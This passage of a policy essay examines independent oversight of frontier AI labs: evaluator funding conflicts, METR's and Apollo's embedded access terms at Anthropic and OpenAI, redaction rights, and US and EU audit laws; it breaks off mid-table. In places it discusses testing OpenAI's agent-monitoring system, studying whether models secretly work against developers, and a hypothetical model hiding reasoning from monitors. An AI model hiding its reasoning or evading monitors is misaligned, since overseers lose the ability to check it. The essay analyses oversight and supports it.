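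Protos cites Forbes reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 and had donated at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

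METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list is incomplete. Coefficient Giving funds AVERI and Epoch AI, so any concern about its money applies more clearly to those two groups.

Even if Bass is right about where the money came from, a favourable review would benefit METR only if it raised the value of Anthropic's shares and the foundation then passed some of the gain on to METR. Personal relationships may matter more. Protos quoted a commenter who noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive. In a community this small, an evaluator's staff may worry about offending people they know, even when no money is at stake.

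METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses direct payments, but not friendships or donors who own shares in a developer. METR says it reduces other conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It published the disclosure that Gyges used against it, and its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is some evidence that these ties haven't made it uncritical.

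### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept most of them private so that models couldn't learn the answers during training. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

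Around when OpenAI announced its o3 model, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark. In January 2025, a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more transparent. He said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement.

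OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set Epoch held back for checking. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and nobody has shown that it did. Epoch later measured a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, but OpenAI had tested a different version under different conditions, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

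Still, people who read the December announcement should have been told that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. They could then have waited for a score on the problems Epoch held back. If the mathematicians had known, they could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI.

Epoch now publishes the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This is more informative than METR's list of names. But OpenAI had commissioned problems from Epoch, and a donor list would reveal a similar arrangement only if it included paid commissions.

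Other developers pay for tests too. In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for funding to build evaluations of whether AI models can, for example, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. Such programmes can produce useful tests, provided the public knows who paid and whether the developer can see the answers.

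### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's expected investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

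An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and limit how long they could assess the same company. Koivula and Tlaie also recognise sources of bias other than payment, such as assessors still holding shares from an earlier job or hoping to work for the company later. They want profession-wide rules to supplement the fund.

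How assessors are chosen matters as much as the pooled funding that pays them. Pooled funding was only one part of the Gujarat reform. A fund that paid whichever evaluator the developer picked would leave the developer with most of its influence.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. This would be practical because the Forum already has a fund for AI safety research. But the Forum is an industry body, and developers could use their position in it to shape the rules. If membership were voluntary, a developer that disliked the fund's choices could also stop contributing.

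The fund would also depend on developers to give its assessors access. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected way for assessors to report interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund could not easily impose them on the companies that pay for it.

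## Evaluators working inside developers: access and the right to publish

An evaluator with its own money still needs a developer to show it unreleased models and internal records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In the passage, which Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Amodei described this access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to providing it whatever its competitors did.

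Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day. According to Reuters, Amodei also said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

METR had already sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March and one to OpenAI in July, but each had a single system to test. METR's ordinary evaluations also left developers more control over the text than Amodei's principle would allow. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit that summary, although METR approved the final text.

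### The October negotiations

Reuters' account of the talks that followed relies mainly on two people with knowledge of them who spoke anonymously. They said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take know-how to rivals.

One of the two described some of the precautions under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. These employees could stop an evaluator from copying secrets, but they could also hear what other staff tell the evaluator, so staff with complaints may keep quiet. The limit on working at two companies would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would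 have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other evaluators could take its place.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they got used to working together. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

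These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve newcomers' reports. OpenAI's power to redact could also give it a lot of control, depending on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Another person familiar with earlier dealings with the companies said that evaluators may need information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a risk.

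By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reports. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic presented the arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing everything. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Anthropic would show this information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

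Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR had to ask OpenAI for each dataset during the Hugging Face investigation, but at Anthropic it has a much better chance of coming across a document that nobody thought to mention.

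Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design) remain off limits. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when it judges the stakes high enough.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic could still stretch a category to remove something embarrassing, but METR could then tell readers that it disagreed.

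How much this protects readers depends on how narrow the categories are. Readers of METR's 5 November review, for example, knew that Anthropic had cut important evidence but couldn't check the main estimate.

METR's embedded team has signed binding agreements and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and makes it easier for METR to work for several developers at once, but it also prevents METR colleagues outside the team from checking the evidence behind its conclusions. If the six team members misread something or gradually adopt Anthropic's point of view, Anthropic's own staff may be the people best placed to notice.

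There is little public evidence yet of what evaluators can achieve with the new access. METR lists two reviews since the announcement, both of Anthropic's August risk report, but one appeared only five days later, and METR had already spent weeks on the other.

### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give them, and they need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and also gets access like an employee's.

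SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Clubic reports that newer partners start with fewer rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is a good reason to limit what newcomers see but a weaker reason to control what they publish, because evaluators with narrow access have fewer secrets to reveal. Newcomers must also submit their reports for approval at the stage when those hoping to move to a higher tier have a strong incentive to please Anthropic.

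The lowest tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard, which is that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic could give newcomers the same publication rights as METR from the start and increase their access later. Biological weapons are a special case because some details could help an attacker, but Anthropic could remove those without having to approve the whole report.

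### OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood

OpenAI's pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, before either chief executive made his pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and they published an account of the pilot on 22 October. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. The devices OpenAI gave them never left the premises. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, so OpenAI had already used minders before the companies discussed them with evaluators in the autumn.

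METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers cannot tell how much OpenAI cut. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was not intended to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

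OpenAI had good reason to keep the full report private, because a detailed list of a security system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. But the evaluators could have said how many passages OpenAI removed, and whether the cuts affected their conclusions, without revealing any weaknesses.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more generous than the pilot in several respects, but their terms differ. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

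Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

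Under a further clause, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The clause guards against publishing a careless remark as fact. But employees may say less to Apollo if they expect it to ask the company to confirm their statements, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of information.

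METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two also plan another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they had not agreed on its scope.

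Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That could be valuable for safety, but it does less to inform the public.

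The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Two | Six |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Three weeks | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | One monitoring system | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice |
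| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk staff | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| What the public gets | METR's assessments | A broad summary | Two reports |
| What the developer can remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Can the evaluator discuss the cuts? | Yes, and say whether they were justified | No | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

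Apollo's rights over redactions are close to METR's at Anthropic. The arrangements differ more in access and scope. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

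Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, watched evaluators negotiate with the company over small improvements in access during his last week there. thezvi quotes him as saying he asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support him on this point.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to ITPro, OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The accord doesn't specify how outside reviews should work, so OpenAI can plausibly satisfy it by doing much less than Altman promised.

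Some of this work may not have begun by December. Apollo's project had no known start date when it was announced, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Of the arrangements announced by then, only METR's at Anthropic came close to what the two chief executives had pledged.

### When a finding depends on excluded information

A hypothetical case shows how Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could work. Suppose METR's team notices that a new Anthropic model solves hard problems while writing down much less of its reasoning than earlier models, and suspects that a new architecture lets the model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

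METR can compare the new model's written reasoning with that of earlier models and publish the result without knowing the architecture. But it would need to know the architecture to explain the effect, or to judge whether the next model will be even harder to monitor, so the team asks Anthropic about it.

If Anthropic explains the design to METR, METR can reach a better-informed conclusion, but Anthropic will probably require it to leave the design out of its report. METR can still tell readers that it has seen the evidence and whether it thinks Anthropic was right to withhold it. Readers have to trust METR about the cause, but they know that its conclusion relies on evidence they haven't seen.

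If Anthropic refuses to explain, METR's right to discuss redactions helps little, because METR has no information for Anthropic to redact. METR can publish only the weaker finding that monitoring has become harder for unknown reasons. It could presumably add that Anthropic refused to explain, since the company can't veto what METR writes about its practices. This is why METR, in its October proposal, asked for openness about limits on access as well as redactions.

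The hardest case is when METR doesn't notice the effect at all. Employees who know about the new design aren't supposed to tell METR about it without approval, so METR may not learn about it if it doesn't think to ask.

The other exclusions could cause similar trouble. If Anthropic's lawyers direct the investigation of an incident, some of the resulting documents may be legally privileged, and METR would have to work out what happened from other records. If a model misbehaves while working for a customer, much of the evidence may be in that customer's data.

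An OpenAI employee might tell Apollo that a new architecture hid some of a model's reasoning. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo's own tests established it. If OpenAI neither confirmed it nor provided the means to test it, Apollo could report that the company had declined, but might have to describe the subject so vaguely that readers learned little.

Developers could reduce the conflict by letting one or two evaluators see the architecture if they agree not to work for a competitor for some time. These evaluators could publish their judgement of how the design affects monitoring without revealing how the design works. Anthropic has said it fears that evaluators who work elsewhere could leak the design, and this condition would directly address that fear.

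### How much assurance the arrangements provide

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are one way to compare these arrangements. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit in which the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, the auditor gets progressively more access and relies less on the company's word.

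Ratings of the new arrangements on this scale are approximate, because the levels describe finished audits and most of the work has barely started. OpenAI's pilot reached AAL-1 at most. It lasted three weeks and covered one system, and the evaluators did not verify the fixes to weaknesses that OpenAI reported. The four November projects also look like AAL-1. Apollo's is longer and deeper than the pilot, but OpenAI still selects much of what Apollo sees.

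METR's access at Anthropic could support an audit at AAL-2 if METR uses it to check the company's claims against internal records instead of relying on written answers. AAL-3 looks unlikely while Anthropic can exclude whole subjects and decide when to make exceptions. AAL-4 is out of reach because METR works on Anthropic's computers and reads records kept by Anthropic's systems, so a company determined to deceive it could keep the important information elsewhere.

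### Too few people, too close to the company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed METR's access but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests. In his experience of security audits, a small team finds real problems in the areas it has time to examine, but its lack of findings in other areas should not reassure anyone.

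METR's experience supports him. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' AI analysis agents often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Better models may help, but an evaluator that relies on a developer's model to investigate that developer's models needs people to check the output.

Six people can still do useful work if they choose what to examine. Staff who don't know which records METR will read next have a reason to keep all of them accurate. The surprise re-checks in Gujarat similarly affected more readings than the ones the colleges took. This depends on METR being able to look around without asking first, which its access at Anthropic should allow to some extent. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so they have less opportunity to surprise anyone. METR can also make its limits clear by listing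 the subjects it didn't have time to study.

Working beside Anthropic's employees every day could make METR's team more sympathetic to them. In Short and colleagues' study, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. METR's staff also already have social ties to people at AI companies, and the team's separation from its METR colleagues makes any such sympathy harder to correct. METR could replace two of the six team members every year, which would bring in people with a fresh view while keeping most of the team's knowledge of the company. It would also be sensible to bar members from taking a job at Anthropic for some time after they leave the team.

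Gyges' objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer, because METR's right to publish doesn't guarantee it continued access. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would hurt Anthropic's reputation, since Anthropic has promoted the arrangement in public and METR could announce that it had lost access. That may deter Anthropic from dismissing METR abruptly, but it would do less to stop the company from responding more slowly to requests or sharing less about its architecture.

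OpenAI can stop working with an evaluator without ending an arrangement early, because its assessments are short and it can decline to arrange another. Transluce, for example, will be writing its first report while hoping for broader access in the follow-on project. A developer could reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators by guaranteeing them access for two or three years and agreeing in advance on the few reasons that would justify ending it early.

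### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Clubic's summary of the argument, a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators send people in to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

The comparison with bank examiners explains well why evaluators need to be inside. Outsiders who see only a finished model know little about how the company trained it or what worries its staff, just as a bank's published accounts show only part of its risk. But the comparison also shows what METR lacks. Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice.

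The difference in legal powers between bank examiners and METR matters more than the difference in numbers. In the United States, bank examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its executives. A bank can't pick a friendlier examiner, send one home after a bad report, or declare its most valuable business off limits. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it could warn the company's leaders and publish its concerns, but nobody would have to act on them.

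METR can publish its reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Redactions therefore hinder METR more than they would an examiner, because an examiner can still give secret evidence to an agency with the power to intervene, while METR mostly has to persuade people who can read only what Anthropic has left in.

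## Laws and public bodies that protect outside scrutiny

Legislators have begun to give people who scrutinise AI developers some of the legal backing that bank examiners already have. A law can give them access, secure funding for their work, grant them a right to publish, or protect people from retaliation for what they report. The table compares the main US and European rules on outside review.

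| Rule | Status and date | Access | Money | Right to publish | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | No | No | Safety staff |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | No | No | Left to general state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Staff protection from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Materials the auditor needs | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | No, the developer publishes a redacted report | Safety staff |
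| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | No | No | No | Auditors' own employees |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Free model access for some evaluators | No | Developer can usually delay publication by 30 business days at most | Evaluators who act in good faith |
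| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, sent to committee in July 2026 | Records, staff and systems | Developer hires the evaluator | No, but the government gets the report directly | No |

### Yearly audits in Illinois

The laws in California and New York mainly require developers to publish information about how they manage risk. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent verification. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this requirement as a significant addition to the other two states' approach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires a yearly outside audit.

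The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (an official text from before final passage) applies its audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a serious danger that one incident could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each must also hire an auditor every year to check that it has met these and related duties.

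An auditor can therefore confirm that a company kept its promises without judging whether the promises were good enough. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made demanding commitments and missed a few. Still, the audit would be a check on companies that drop a test when a launch date approaches.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the act. The developer can require that the auditor read them only on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly let the auditor interview employees or run the model. Written records might not have revealed the flaw that a METR employee found in Anthropic's monitoring, because finding it took three weeks of attacking the system.

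Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither party can have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the act doesn't define. It presumably covers shares, but a court or regulator would have to decide whether it also covers the money a firm such as Accenture earns by helping clients use Anthropic's models. Even under a strict reading, the developer could replace an auditor after a critical report, as plants in Gujarat could before the experiment there.

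Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to tell readers whether the redactions were justified, a right METR has under its agreement with Anthropic.

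State officials may not see much more than the public. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and the provision that lets them request the report also allows redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the text gives officials no clear right to an unredacted report, and without one they can't check whether the company hid a damaging finding by calling it a trade secret.

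A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies the audit rule covers have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The list of punishable violations doesn't separately mention withholding material from an auditor, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary access doesn't meet the act's requirements.

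Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard, since large developers operate in all of them. That seems right for disclosure, but developers have until 2028 to meet the audit requirement, and Congress might replace that state rule before then.

### Recognised auditors in California

California has focused on who may call themselves an auditor. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are officially recognised outside evaluators. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls for the agency to consider an evaluator's expertise, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from control by the company it assesses. An IVO can charge that company market-rate fees if they don't depend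 on the IVO's findings.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access, so a company can decline an assessment it expects to be tough. Recognition could still help buyers or insurers distinguish competent evaluators from poor ones, and the agency can suspend an IVO that misrepresents its work.

An early version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer with a certified model would have started any lawsuit over harm with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final version, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. The original incentive would have brought evaluators more work, but it would also have rewarded developers for finding a lenient evaluator.

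The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, most of METR's past evaluations would not count as covered audits, because they were not checking compliance with a state law.

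AB 1405 also restricts auditors from seeking jobs at the companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version forbids seeking or accepting a job there only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore deliver a favourable report and apply for a job at the company a month later. Because developers regularly hire evaluators, the longer ban would have given much better protection, though it would also have made auditors harder to recruit.

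Kalkar and colleagues list smaller steps in other states: a Connecticut pilot with up to five IVOs, a Virginia law that asks a commission to study the idea, and an Ohio bill for voluntary licences. These could show whether officials can tell good evaluators from bad ones before any state requires an IVO's approval.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 do not require audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts them with Illinois on this point. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. This lets the public compare companies, but a developer could comply by reporting that outsiders had little involvement.

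The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. They are exempt if they can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

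The code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators for assessing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. A signatory's disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

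This comes closest to a right to publish of any arrangement in force. But it doesn't give evaluators access to a developer's internal records, and the developer sets the criteria for admitting them to the free programme. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and try to prove its compliance another way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of what happens when a signatory ignores the code.

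### How a verification organisation would work

Federal legislators have proposed a much stronger role for IVOs. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, they introduced its section on frontier developers the following month as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

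The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts roughly five companies in that group.

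A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate. These rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and once the first suitable IVO was licensed, developers would have a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027, developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO before about mid-2028.

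The developer would pick a licensed IVO "of its choice", as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, puts it. The bill's section on verification sets no minimum term for an IVO and no limits on dismissing one, although the Commerce Department's rules could add them. With only about five companies in the market, losing one as a client could cost an IVO a large share of its income. Licensing would exclude the worst evaluators, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one.

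The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards and management were adequate, not only whether the developer followed its own rules. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A safety evaluator would find this difficult to judge. METR, for example, can estimate what a model is able to do, but it has no special expertise in predicting the value of new medicines or faster economic growth. Unless Commerce wrote narrower rules, a developer could justify enormous risks by predicting enormous benefits.

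An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would improve on current practice, in which the company usually reads a draft first and can influence its wording. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion on the plan. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days of receiving it.

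If new evidence undermined an earlier reassuring finding, the IVO would have seven days to submit another report. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could suspend the model's development or use, first under a provisional order of up to 45 days and then under renewable orders of up to 90 days.

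IVOs would have some reason to be strict, because Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO might therefore list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to see.

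The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few small evaluators could take the financial risk of assessing a frontier model without this protection. Under the bill, an IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages for a catastrophe.

### When a developer withholds information

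The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give an IVO timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. Developers could impose confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. If a developer refused a request, such as one for the records of a training run, the IVO could also refer the refusal to the attorney general.

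A court could then order the developer to comply and impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. At the maximum, a year's penalties would total $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company that only just qualified as very large. OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times that much, and one of them might decide that keeping a valuable secret was worth the penalty, but it would also have to defy a court order, which it could not easily do.

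The developer would probably argue that the IVO didn't need the records. The IVO would have to explain why it did, which is hard to do without having seen them. It would have the same difficulty if it didn't know the records existed, though its right to question staff should help with that.

Under a separate procedure, federal officials, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask the under secretary to review redactions that seemed too broad. The under secretary could read the full report before deciding. The IVO could not formally request a review.

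In return for these powers, the bill would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its summary of the bill. If the bill passed in its current form, Illinois's audits might never begin, though a similar federal audit would start within a year.

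That would matter most if the federal rules proved weak or the administration didn't enforce them. States would keep some influence, because the bill allows state attorneys general who opt in to sue developers under the federal rules. Some in the industry object to the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

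Developers have accepted a much looser commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so if a company refused an auditor's request, the auditor could rely only on the company's wish to avoid embarrassment.

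### Which insiders the law protects

Outside evaluators often learn what to look for from employees. The next table shows who can speak under the main whistleblower rules, and to whom.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
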